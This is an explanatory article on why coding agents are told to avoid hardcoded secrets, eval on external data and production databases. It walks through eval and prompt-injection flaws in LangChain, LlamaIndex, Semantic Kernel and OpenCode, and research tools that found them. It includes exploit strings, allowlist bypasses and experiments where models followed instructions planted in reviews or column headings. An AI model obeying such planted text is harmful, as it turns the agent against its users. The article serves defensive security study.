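# Why coding agents are told not to hardcode secrets, evaluate external data or touch production databases

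## What the three rules say and what they guard against

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands in a loop to finish a task. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the Cursor editor's agent mode. The model only produces text, so to change a file or run a command it writes a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next call. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers, reports that in 2026 such agents run shell commands, install packages, use the network and push changes to shared code by themselves. Many developers switch on auto-accept, so the agent works with all of their permissions and hardly anyone looks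 at the individual steps.

Developers commonly give these agents three security rules: keep credentials out of code, never pass external input to eval or exec, and stay away from production databases. The rules usually appear in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads as standing guidance for a project. The file can also describe the project's tools, folder layout and the commands the agent can run, according to GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md*.

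### The rules in published guidance

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre in California, gives its programmers a sample checklist for agents to work through before each commit, the step that records a change in a project's history. The agent searches the changed files for secrets (keys, tokens, private keys and embedded passwords), which grant access to whoever holds them. If it finds one, it must stop and require rotation, which means that someone issues a new credential and cancels the exposed one. The checklist also forbids silent repairs, because if an agent deleted a password from a file without reporting it, nobody would know it had been there.

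The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes text that developers can paste into an instruction file. Its secrets rule is "Never include API keys, passwords, or secrets in code output" (OpenSSF, 2025). The text directs the agent to use environment variables (values that the operating system gives a program when it starts) or a vault (a service that stores secrets and releases them on request). Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, explained that models learn from vast amounts of code, much of it insecure, so a developer who wants secure code has to ask for it. By its own account, the OpenSSF guide is based on expert opinion and a reading of the literature, and it warns that irrelevant instructions can make the resulting code worse.

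The same OpenSSF text tells the agent not to use exec or eval on user input in Python, and Berkeley Lab's checklist tells it to flag either function when used on untrusted data. Both functions run a string as program code. In Python, eval computes a single expression, so `eval("3 * 7")` returns 21, while exec runs whole statements, such as function definitions and loops. This is dangerous when the string comes from external data, which is any text that someone other than the user or developer could have written, such as a bug report on GitHub (an "issue"), a web page, a database row, or the README of a package the project depends on. OWASP's cheat sheet has no eval rule because it leaves general secure coding to OWASP's other sheets.

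A production database is the live database that serves a product's real users, unlike the development or staging copies that programmers use for testing. The published wording varies most on this rule. Berkeley Lab wants no long-lived cloud keys or production tokens in the environment the agent can reach. OWASP tells developers not to let agents use production credentials from the development environment. Both rules are about credentials, so readers have to infer that they apply to production databases.

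The database host Supabase offers an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. One of the server's tools, `execute_sql`, runs queries that the agent sends in SQL, the usual language for reading and changing databases. Supabase's first recommendation to customers is "Don't connect to production". It advises customers who must connect real data to use read-only mode, which runs every query as a database user without the right to change anything. In a separate article, Supabase says never to connect agents directly to production data, though it allows for exceptions at companies with extremely strict controls.

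### Code, the agent's own program, and its actions

A security rule for agents can govern the code an agent writes for others to run, the software that turns the model's tool calls into real operations, or what the agent does while it works. The three rules differ in which of these they cover, and none covers them all.

As OpenSSF and Berkeley Lab word it, the eval rule covers code that an agent writes. If an agent builds a web form that passes input to eval, a stranger can submit code months after the agent's session has ended, and the server will run it. A line in AGENTS.md cannot change the agent's own program, so if that program passes the model's output to eval, its maintainers have to follow the rule themselves. Read literally, the rule also doesn't cover the agent's actions. A coding agent that sends a string to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, does much the same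 thing as eval, even if no file in the project contains a call to eval.

The secrets rule also starts with written code, but it extends to project files, prompts and the agent's configuration. OWASP asks developers to keep secrets out of the project's folders, because agents read straight from the disk and may send what they read to the company that runs the model. A `.gitignore` file keeps private files out of shared code, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading or sending them. Berkeley Lab also tells users not to paste secrets into prompts. Supabase's sample configuration for connecting an agent uses the name of an environment variable in place of the access token itself.

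The production rule applies almost entirely to the agent's actions. It barely covers migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure. An agent can write a migration and test it on a development copy without breaking the rule, and the script will still run against the live database when the team releases it. Any protection at that point comes from code review.

### Older roots

Programmers had the two coding rules long before agents existed. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. MITRE's *CWE-95*, which dates from 2006, is the entry for eval injection: a program receives input from elsewhere and passes it to a function such as eval without neutralising the code in it. One of the entry's examples is a script that asks a user for a list of numbers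 and adds them up. The careless version hands the typed line to eval, roughly like this:

```python
numbers = eval(input("Numbers, separated by commas: "))
```

A user who types `2, 3, 5` gets the expected sum. A user who types an expression that opens a file makes Python open the file. The repair cuts the line at its commas and converts each piece into a whole number:

```python
numbers = [int(n) for n in input("Numbers: ").split(",")]
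```

Now anything other than a number causes an error, and the typed string never runs. MITRE's first recommendation is to rewrite the program like this, so that it does not need eval. MITRE has less trust in filters for malicious input because they are likely to miss at least one. It also discourages a popular substitute, Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which does not execute code but can use up the computer's memory when given deeply nested input. The entry, last revised in April 2026, lists AI and machine learning as a technology in which the weakness is often prevalent.

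For years, Python's documentation for `eval` had no security warning. DanielRuf (2024) reported the omission in May, after reading a blog post about code injection caused by generative AI. Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra then wrote a warning, which Python added to the documentation, that the function executes arbitrary code and that calling it with user-supplied input may create a vulnerability.

MITRE's *CWE-798* covers hardcoded credentials, and MITRE rates the likelihood that someone will exploit them as high, compared with medium for eval injection. The inbound form is a built-in password that unlocks the product itself and is the same in every copy. The outbound form is a password that the program uses to log in to another system. An agent that writes a quick script to query a database is likely to produce the outbound form, and anyone who can read the code then has the password. Distributing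 only the compiled program helps little, since MITRE considers it usually very simple to extract a password from it. MITRE advises storing credentials outside the code in an encrypted file or database with tight access. A plain-text configuration file is inadequate because everyone who can read it can use the password.

Language models introduced a new way for outside text to become instructions, called prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads as data. Early work assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an attacker who, without touching the victim's system, plants the text in a web page, email or code package that the model will read later. They named this indirect prompt injection and argued that letting a model process untrusted retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary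 code.

Greshake and colleagues built a chat application on GPT-4 with mock tools for searching, fetching web addresses, handling email and storing notes. They showed that planted text could make the model fetch new instructions, in this case to talk like a pirate, from a simulated attacker's server. Planted text also steered Bing Chat, a real product, and got past filters that stopped the same prompts when a user typed them. In the test closest to programming, they hid instructions in a comment inside a package and looked at what GitHub Copilot, then a tool for completing lines of code, suggested to a developer who had the package open. The attack was possible, but it was very sensitive to context and lost much of its effect inside larger applications.

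That result shows the limit of the comparison with code. A Python interpreter runs any valid string that reaches eval, whereas a model follows a planted sentence only some of the time. Attacks are therefore less likely to succeed, but defenders have no firm boundary to test. Berkeley Lab tells its programmers that the model has no reliable way to tell data from instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running. By recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, although the count would also be low if attacks were simply rare. Either way, teams have reason to follow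 OWASP's advice to assume that planted text will sometimes get through, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach.

### Data, sink and authority

An attack of this kind needs external data, a sink that runs it, and authority worth abusing. The word "sink" comes from static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code. Static analysis traces paths from sources, where input enters a program, to sinks, where the input acts on something else. For agents, the sinks that matter are places where a program runs text as instructions, such as eval, a shell, or a database's query engine. Text can reach a sink through the model, which sometimes rewrites it on the way.

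Authority is what a process can do with the credentials, files and network access it can reach. A sink runs with the authority of the program around it. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a documentation page for small programmable cameras, warns that input passed to eval or exec can do anything the calling script could do, including deleting every file on the device. OWASP (2025) made similar distinctions in its list of risks for AI agents, published that December with contributions from more than 100 people. According to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list has separate entries for malicious content that redirects an agent, unexpected code execution, and abuse of identity and privilege.

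The eval rule removes a sink, meaning a place where external data could run as code. The secrets and production rules remove authority, in the form of credentials and database access. None of them removes external data, and it is hard to see how a rule could, because an agent that read no bug reports, documentation or dependencies would be of little use to a programmer.

Suppose a shop selling garden seeds asks a coding agent for a program to import price lists. Suppliers upload a spreadsheet with a discount column, which usually contains a formula like `0.9 * price`. The agent writes a line that passes each cell to `eval`, and puts the password for the shop's live order database at the top of the same file. One supplier enters an expression that counts the rows in the customer table. The cell is external data, `eval` is the sink that runs it as code, and the password gives that code access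 to the database. The import finishes without an error, and the price list shows the number of customers as a discount.

Under the eval rule, the program would have accepted only plain percentages, converted them to numbers and rejected that cell. The secrets rule alone would have done less, because moving the password to an environment variable hides it from people who read the source code, but not from the running program or any expression that eval runs inside it. To limit what the supplier's cell could do in the database, the shop would have to give the import program an account that can reach only prices. MITRE suggests something close to this for programs that must log in to another system.

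The agent can also read the spreadsheet itself. Suppose the import fails on one file, the developer asks the agent to find out why, and a cell in the comments column contains a request to list all customer addresses in the error report. If the model follows the request, it produces a call to `execute_sql`, and the sink is the database's query engine. Removing every eval from the project would not prevent this. A developer who read the call before approving it, as Supabase recommends, could stop it. With auto-accept on, the harm depends on which database the agent is connected to. If it is a development copy with made-up records, the call would expose no real addresses.

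An accident can happen without a supplier if there is a sink and authority. For example, the developer asks the agent to delete some test orders, but the agent is connected to the live database and deletes real ones. Read-only mode would have blocked that deletion, but it would have allowed the request in the comments column because listing addresses only requires read access.

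## LangChain's calculator and the first eval flaws in language-model frameworks

The seed shop is fictional, but LangChain, a popular framework of ready-made parts for building applications on language models, had much the same fault in early 2023. Its calculator, LLMMathChain, took questions in ordinary language. Because models often got sums wrong, it used a model to turn the question into Python and then ran the code.

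MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) is the flaw's entry in the CVE list, a public register of vulnerabilities in particular products. It covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw at 9.8 out of 10 in its *CVE-2023-29374* (2023). According to the scoring data in *CVE-2023-29374*, from the security company Wiz's database, the score is high because an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by a victim.

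### From a question to exec

In outline, the calculator did this:

```python
question = input("Ask a maths question: ")
code = ask_model("Write Python that answers this: " + question)
exec(code)
```

When a user asks for 17% of 2,350, LangChain puts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the user's words, and sends it to the model. The model returns a line such as `print(17 * 2350 / 100)`. LangChain passes that line to Python's `exec`, which runs it and prints 399.5.

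The user didn't type any code, but the question determined what the code would do, and LangChain didn't check that the question was about maths. If the user asks for the name of the folder the program is running in, the model can write a line that looks it up, and exec will run that too. A folder name is harmless, but a question can also get exec to do anything else the program is allowed to do. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a maths website of this kind and suggests that a cleverly worded question could produce code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

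With ordinary eval injection, the attacker has to write working Python. Here the model writes it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, pointed out that an attacker therefore needs little security knowledge, and that many different questions can lead to the same code, which makes it hard to screen questions for bad ones. (RCE is remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine.)

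### An evaluator that only does arithmetic

LangChain's maintainers repaired the calculator by replacing general Python with an evaluator that accepts only arithmetic. The model still translates the question, but into an expression like `17 * 2350 / 100`. A minimal evaluator of this type takes a few lines:

```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

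def calc(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        return OPS[type(node.op)](calc(node.left), calc(node.right))
    raise ValueError("not arithmetic")

calc(ast.parse("17 * 2350 / 100", mode="eval").body)
```

`ast.parse` reads the text into a tree of numbers and operations without running it. `calc` then works through the tree and stops with an error at anything other than a number or one of the four operations. Opening a file requires a function call, so `calc` rejects any expression that tries it. An attacker who fully controls the model's output can cause a wrong answer, or perhaps tie up the computer with an enormous expression, but can't read a file.

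Telling the model in the prompt to write only mathematics would not have removed the exec call. The application would have been safe only as long as the model followed that instruction, whatever wording an attacker tried and whichever model was in use. The evaluator applies the same rules to anything the model writes, but it must interpret the expression itself. An evaluator that does a superficial check and then passes the text to eval still has the original vulnerability.

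The repair also has limits. An arithmetic evaluator can't sort a table or draw a chart, so developers who want a model to do those things need another solution, especially for agents whose purpose is to run code. Other parts of LangChain also ran model-written code. Liu, Deng and colleagues examined version 0.0.232 and listed flaws in five LangChain functions, none of them the calculator. Four ran the model's code unchecked, and the fifth used eval while loading a prompt from a file. The calculator in Griptape, another framework, had the same fault as LangChain's.

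### LlamaIndex and instructions hidden in data

Only the person asking the question could attack LangChain's calculator. In August 2024 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI, published two advisories about LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to documents and other data. Both described attacks that used indirect prompt injection, so someone other than the user could carry them out.

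HiddenLayer's advisory *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) concerns Evaporate, a LlamaIndex integration that extracts structured records from loose text. A developer names a field, such as a price. Evaporate shows the model some of the text and asks for a Python function that finds the field, and LlamaIndex passes the function to exec. If the text comes from a web page containing a hidden instruction, the model may mistake the instruction for part of the developer's request and return the function the attacker wanted. The programmers acknowledged the risk in a code comment: "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution." The code also stops each function after one second, but this timeout doesn't restrict what the function can do before then.

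HiddenLayer's other advisory concerns the Pandas query engine, which answers questions about a table (pandas is a Python library for tables). The engine shows the model the column headings and the first few rows, and the model writes an expression to answer the user's question. HiddenLayer put an instruction in a column heading. A user could then ask an innocent question about the table, and the model would return the attacker's expression.

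LlamaIndex ran these expressions through functions named `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`, which checked the code against an allowlist. The allowlist permitted nine libraries, including pandas and several for drawing charts. But pandas can load a pickle, Python's format for saving objects, from a web address, and a pickle can contain code that runs as it loads. An expression that used only pandas therefore passed the check, then fetched and ran the attacker's code. HiddenLayer noted that other permitted functions could read and write files on the victim's computer.

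So an allowlist is only as safe as the most powerful thing on it. Multiplication is harmless with any numbers, but a large library includes functions that its developers never meant untrusted users to call. LlamaIndex had already tried to fix this engine once, after Liu, Deng and colleagues reported that it ran the model's code unchecked. The same researchers later bypassed the fix, again through a third-party library.

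Two years later, in September 2026, HiddenLayer reported the weakness in a coding agent, Mistral Vibe. The agent runs some commands without asking the user, and it ignored environment variables when deciding whether a command needed approval. Those variables can change what an approved program such as Git does, and can even make it run arbitrary code.

LlamaIndex's maintainers did not accept the 2024 reports as new vulnerabilities. They replied that their security policy exempts both components from CVE numbers, because Evaporate's use of exec is common knowledge and the documentation warns about the experimental package that contains `safe_eval`. This policy is defensible, since anyone who reads the documentation has been warned, but it does not protect the users of an application whose developer did not read it. It also means that CVE counts omit some exploitable flaws.

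### Working backwards from exec

Each of these reports concerned one product. To find out how common the pattern was, Liu, Deng and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to look for it in 11 Python frameworks. Their paper first appeared in 2023, and the final version came out at a security conference in October 2024.

The textbook method for this is taint analysis, which follows untrusted input, here the user's question or the model's reply, from variable to variable towards a sink. This is slow in a framework with more than a thousand source files, so LLMSmith uses a cruder method. It starts at each sink, a use of eval, exec or `subprocess.run` (a function that starts other programs), and looks for functions that call the one containing it. It then looks for the callers of those functions, and so on until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The resulting call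 chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that a user's input reaches the sink, so the researchers checked each chain by hand.

LLMSmith produced 51 chains, of which 44 could run arbitrary code. Some of the rest were false alarms because two functions shared a name, or because users could not influence the text that reached exec. Others led to a sink with working protection, such as the containers in which AutoGPT, an early agent, ran its code. The chains were short, averaging between two and six calls, depending on the framework. After checking, the researchers had 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17, and the flaws received 13 CVE numbers.

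They then tried the flaws on 51 live applications, which they had found by searching GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and searching app directories for related keywords. An early difficulty was that in some applications the model made up a plausible result instead of running the code. The researchers got round this by asking for things that a model can't work out without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a long number computed from the text).

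They broke into 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through code execution and one through its database queries. On 14 they could take lasting control of the server. Many such applications keep their OpenAI key in an environment variable, which an attacker who got in could read. The sample consisted of likely victims, so the share of vulnerable applications overall is probably lower than a third. Of the 34 applications that they failed to break into, 23 malfunctioned or couldn't run code at all, and two more ran the model's code in the user's own browser, away from the server.

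Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks worked with a plain request. Another seven needed wording that got the model to ignore its restrictions, and two had to get around limits on the code. Wording mattered in PandasAI, for example, because the framework wraps each question in a long template about the table, and the model often missed a short malicious request inside it. This protection was unintentional, and the researchers got past it.

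### Asking the agent to reach the sink

Call tracing has particular trouble with agents because an agent's program usually doesn't name the tool it is about to call. The model names a tool and the program looks it up and runs it, so a search through the source code finds no link between the program and the tool. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in a popular agent that searched documents and checked permissions. If the search text contained a certain label followed by a colon, the tool passed whatever came after the colon to eval. To trigger this, the researchers only had to ask in plain English for a search with that label followed by `print(1)`.

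Their tool, AgentFuzz, found such cases by fuzzing, or running a program many times with varied inputs and observing the results. It also starts from the sinks and traces callers backwards, but uses the incomplete chain as a hint. A language model guesses what the tool is for from the function names in the chain, then writes a request that should make the agent use it. AgentFuzz sends the request and records how close the agent came to the sink. It then rewrites the most promising requests to steer the agent to the right tool or to satisfy a condition such as the label. It reports a flaw only when a harmless test value reaches the sink.

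The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, all using GPT-4o. The agents contained 828 calls to sinks, and AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each call. It found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. The paper's abstract reports 23 CVE numbers, but a later passage reports 27.

They also ran LLMSmith on the same agents. It found 10 of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms, a far worse result than the 44 good chains out of 51 in its own study. That study had relied on people to weed out bad chains, whereas here its competitors were counting the chains themselves, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Of the 25 flaws LLMSmith missed, nine lay behind calls that the program resolves only while running, and 16 involved dangerous functions that were not on its list of three.

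To see what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers reviewed 83 of the sink calls it had cleared. Users had no influence over 78 of them, and strict checks protected another four. The remaining call was a real flaw in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only at the next message in the same chat. At that rate, about ten more flaws would remain among the nearly 800 cleared calls, though a single case is weak evidence for an estimate. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends fuzzing to related flaws that need several of an agent's tools working in sequence.

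One of the reviewed calls was protected in the same way as the repaired calculator. The developers of BiSheng, another of the agents, still called eval but passed it only certain numeric values, and the check held. Many other developers had put their defence in the prompt. TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, had the instruction "Planner must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks", but AgentFuzz still found a flaw there. To exploit 14 of the 34 flaws, attackers would need special wording to get past the model or its instructions, and for five they would need a way around limits on the code.

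### The same route to other sinks

By 2026 researchers were looking beyond eval. In August, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) published *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, which describes eight older kinds of web vulnerability that an attacker can reach through a model, including injection into database queries, page templates and operating system commands. They cite documented cases for five and constructed the other three by analogy. They leave out model-written code because LLMSmith's makers had covered it. They did not search existing software for flaws, so the paper doesn't show how common these vulnerabilities are. Their experiment tested models and prompts on one deliberately vulnerable application that they built themselves.

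The application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address from the server. The server has an administrative page that outsiders can't reach, and the attacks tried to make the model fetch it. In April 2026 the researchers ran ten trials of each attack on seven models. Llama 3.3 complied every time an attacker asked through the chat, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused two of the four direct attacks in every trial, but made unauthorised changes in all ten trials of another.

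Next they wrote a list of permitted addresses into the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. That stopped every direct attack on every model, but Llama 3.3 still followed an attack hidden in a concert review, which said the list now included the administrative page. It did so in ten trials out of ten, compared with six before the rule was added. GPT-oss 120B went from five to none, and the other five models resisted the attack both times. The researchers had also rewritten the review to argue against the rule, and they ran the ten trials one after another in a single conversation, so the rise for Llama doesn't prove that the rule made it more vulnerable. But Llama did break a clear written rule because a review said the rule had changed.

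Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application, not the model, choose the address. The model would supply only a concert's identifier, which the application would check and use to build the address.

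## Semantic Kernel's search filter

Even a short argument needs a check like the one proposed for TicketOracle. In Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, the dangerous argument was a city name. Microsoft described the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in May 2026 and demonstrated it on a small agent that finds hotels. A single prompt made the agent open the Windows calculator on its host machine. Security researchers often use the calculator in such demonstrations because it is harmless, and an attacker who can open it can usually run other programs too.

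LangChain's calculator used a model to write Python. The hotel agent's model only had to supply a value in a tool call, and Semantic Kernel inserted that value into Python code it generated.

### From a city name to eval

The agent keeps its hotels in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which holds records in the program's own memory and needs no separate database. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so the store can find hotels whose descriptions resemble a request. Before comparing vectors, the store narrows down the records with an exact filter. If a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model calls `search_hotels` with `Paris` as the city, and Semantic Kernel pastes that value into a line of Python:

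```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a hotel record, `x`, and returns True if the hotel's city is Paris. The line is still a string, so Semantic Kernel passes it to `eval` to get a function, which it then applies to the hotels.

Suppose the model instead supplies the value `' or 'a' == 'a`, including the quotation marks. The line becomes:

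```python
lambda x: x.city == '' or 'a' == 'a'
```

The first quotation mark in the value closes the one Semantic Kernel opened. Python then compares the city with an empty string and, because of the `or`, checks whether the letter a equals itself. It always does, so every hotel passes the filter. The search still returns only the number of hotels set in the call (two by default), but a user who asked for Paris may get one in Lima.

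An attacker could replace `'a' == 'a'` with a different expression, and Microsoft's researchers used one that started a program. The attack worked only if the attacker could influence what the agent read and the agent's search tool used the in-memory store with its default settings.

A developer could follow the eval rule and still ship this flaw because the call to `eval` was inside Semantic Kernel. An agent following Berkeley Lab's checklist would have searched the hotel project's own files for `eval` and found nothing.

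### Three checks that failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated code injection, so the framework parsed the filter string into a syntax tree, as the arithmetic evaluator does, and inspected the tree before running the filter.

Semantic Kernel first checked that the string was a lambda. This ruled out import statements and class definitions, which Python doesn't allow inside a lambda. But the body of a lambda can be any expression, including a function call. The attacker put code in the body, so the string was still a valid lambda and passed the check.

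The framework then searched the tree for forbidden names such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. A blocklist like this permits any name that isn't on it, and Microsoft's exploit used four missing names, including that of a function that runs shell commands. The search also covered only plain names and names that follow a dot. It didn't inspect lookups that use square brackets, as in `record["city"]`, where the name is an ordinary string, although the exploit worked without using this gap.

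As a last precaution, Semantic Kernel ran the lambda without Python's built-in functions, such as `open` and `print`, which a program can normally use without loading anything. But a program can still reach powerful code without those names. Every value in Python, even a number or an empty list, links to its class, which defines its type. From there a program can reach other classes, some of which can load further parts of Python. Microsoft's researchers followed such links from an ordinary value to a function that runs commands.

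A longer blocklist would have stopped that exploit. But the links are a normal part of the language, and the classes they lead to depend on the Python version and the libraries the application has loaded, so someone writing a blocklist can't know all of them in advance. Blocklists have a similar problem in JavaScript. n8n, a product for automating business tasks, ran users' JavaScript expressions behind a syntax-tree check and a list of forbidden names, and Pillar Security, an AI software security company, found a way around both.

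### The four-layer fix

Microsoft's post lists four layers in the repair. The first permits only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values, and conditions joined with "and" or "or". The second checks that any function the filter calls is on a list of safe ones. The third is still a blocklist, which forbids the attributes that lead from a value to its class and beyond. The last limits plain names to the lambda's parameter, `x` in the example, so a filter can't refer to `os` or `eval`.

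Developers get the fix by upgrading to version 1.39.4 of the Python package. The security company Miggo analysed the code change linked in the public advisories and described only the attribute blocklist, so the other layers of the fix may have come in separate changes.

The value `' or 'a' == 'a` would pass all four layers, because the line it produces contains nothing but comparisons, an `or`, fixed strings and `x`. The layers prevent an injected filter from starting a program, but they don't prevent it from changing which hotels match. For that, Semantic Kernel has to keep the city from becoming part of the code, and Microsoft's source code now has a step for this that the post doesn't mention. It passes the value through `repr`, a Python function that writes a string out with suitable quotation marks around it. The line then reads:

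```python
lambda x: x.city == "' or 'a' == 'a"
```

Python now searches for a city with that name and finds none. According to comments in the same source code, a record has to satisfy every filter in a search. So even before the repair, a developer could have limited the harm by adding a separate filter that showed each customer only their own bookings, because an `or` in the city filter couldn't have switched it off.

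If a program doesn't have to accept filters as text, it can do without the string and the eval:

```python
def matches(hotel):
    return hotel.city == city
```

Here Python compares `city` as a value and never interprets it as code. An attacker has nowhere to insert syntax, so no syntax checks are necessary.

Where a program has to accept expressions, an allowlist, which names what is permitted and rejects the rest, is safer than a blocklist, mainly because omissions do less harm. If developers leave a dangerous name off a blocklist, nobody is likely to notice until an attacker uses it, whereas leaving a useful operation off an allowlist causes an error that a legitimate user will complain about. An allowlist also doesn't need updating each time a new version of Python adds a dangerous function. Developers need to know what their own filters are for, which is much easier than knowing everything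 Python can do.

AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission/predicate.py* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, takes the same approach. The program accepts small Python expressions that test whether a task has met its goal. According to its comments, each expression should be treated as untrusted even though an operator supplied it, because the file containing it passes through other systems first. The program checks the expression against a strict allowlist at the start of a session, so the operator sees any error immediately rather than partway through the work.

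LlamaIndex also had an allowlist, but HiddenLayer got past it because it included the whole of pandas. Semantic Kernel's new list permits operations as small as a comparison, and developers can work out everything a comparison might do. Users can no longer write elaborate filters, but they don't need them to find hotels by city.

The public record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), dates from 19 February and scores the flaw at 10 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives it 9.9 from the same ratings. On 20 February CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that it had no evidence of exploitation. Microsoft later published its post and a copy of the vulnerable hotel agent for people to practise on.

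MITRE and GitLab both advise developers who can't upgrade to avoid the in-memory store in production. Microsoft's documentation recommends the store for prototypes, but also for work that needs high-speed in-memory operations, so some developers may well have used it in live services. Developers who do upgrade still won't know whether anyone attacked while the old version was installed. Microsoft suggests checking the machine's records from that whole period for programs that an agent had no reason to start. If anything looks suspicious, developers should also replace every credential that the agent could reach.

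### A download tool that the model was not supposed to have

Microsoft's post describes another flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#. This flaw didn't involve eval. The framework's SessionsPythonPlugin lets an agent run Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on Microsoft's cloud. Code in the sandbox can't access files on the host, the machine where the agent runs. The plugin's upload and download functions, which run on the host, move files between the two.

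A developer mistakenly gave the download function, `DownloadFileAsync`, the label `[KernelFunction]`. Semantic Kernel offers every function with that label to the model as a tool and describes its arguments. One argument, `localFilePath`, set where on the host the function saved the file. The code didn't check this path, so anyone who could influence the model could choose where the file went.

An attack took two ordinary tool calls. In the first, an injected instruction led the model to create a program inside the sandbox, where it could not harm the host. In the second, the model downloaded the program to the host folder whose contents Windows runs at sign-in, so the program would start the next time the host's owner signed in. Both calls were valid, and the download function saved the file where its arguments specified. Neither the eval rule nor a search for dangerous function names would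 help against this, because saving a file is a common operation and only the choice of folder made it dangerous.

The upload function had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any host path, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy a private key into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read it.

Microsoft removed the label, so the model could no longer call the download function. Microsoft also added a path check for developers who call the function from their own code. The check works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted folders. The order matters because two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". The path `exports/../settings/app.ini` begins with `exports`, but the file is in `settings`. If only `exports` were permitted, a check that compared just the beginning of the text would wrongly allow this path.

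Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package fixes the flaw. For older versions, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) suggests a temporary workaround of adding a filter that checks each call to the two functions and allows only approved paths. MITRE scores this flaw at 10 as well, but classifies it as a different kind of weakness, the failure to keep file paths inside a permitted folder.

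Microsoft says the model was not at fault for either flaw, since its job is to turn language into tool calls. It advises developers to treat any tool argument the model can influence as if the attacker controlled it. A model can still make an attack harder, and people who try the practice version of the hotel agent have to persuade the model before they can reach eval. But the TicketOracle experiment showed that some models are far easier to persuade than others.

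To follow the advice, developers check arguments in the tool's own code, so a hotel search would reject any city that isn't in its table. Some arguments, such as a path on the host, are better left out of the parameters the model can set. Checking arguments is harder with a coding agent's shell tool because its argument is a whole command, so developers have to limit what the command can reach instead, for example with a sandbox.

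### OpenCode and the address that reached PowerShell

External data can reach a sink without passing through a model. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can connect to remote MCP servers, some of which require the developer to sign in. These servers supply the web address of their sign-in page, which OpenCode opens in the developer's browser. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) explains how a malicious server could use that address to run code on the developer's computer.

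OpenCode opened the browser with a popular package called `open`. On Windows, and on WSL, which runs Linux programs inside Windows, the package inserted the address into a command for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. It did not escape the address by marking special characters as plain text. If part of the address was written as a PowerShell command, PowerShell ran it with the developer's access to the machine.

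This attack has the same structure as the one on the hotel filter, with a server's address in place of the city and PowerShell in place of eval. But the address never passed through OpenCode's model, so neither instructions in AGENTS.md nor training against prompt injection could have helped. The attack worked only if a developer started the sign-in, and adding the server to OpenCode's configuration was not enough. A safe server could also become dangerous later if an attacker broke into it or took over its domain name.

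Checking that an address begins with `http` or `https`, a common defense, doesn't help here because the malicious address is a valid HTTPS address. OpenCode added this check, but it fixed the vulnerability by updating to a newer version of `open`, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), puts the address in quotation marks correctly.

Pillar Security, which found the flaw, recommends keeping untrusted addresses out of shell commands altogether and passing arguments to programs separately. The difference is easy to see in Python with `wc`, a program on Linux and macOS that counts the words in a file:

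```python
subprocess.run("wc " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["wc", name])
```

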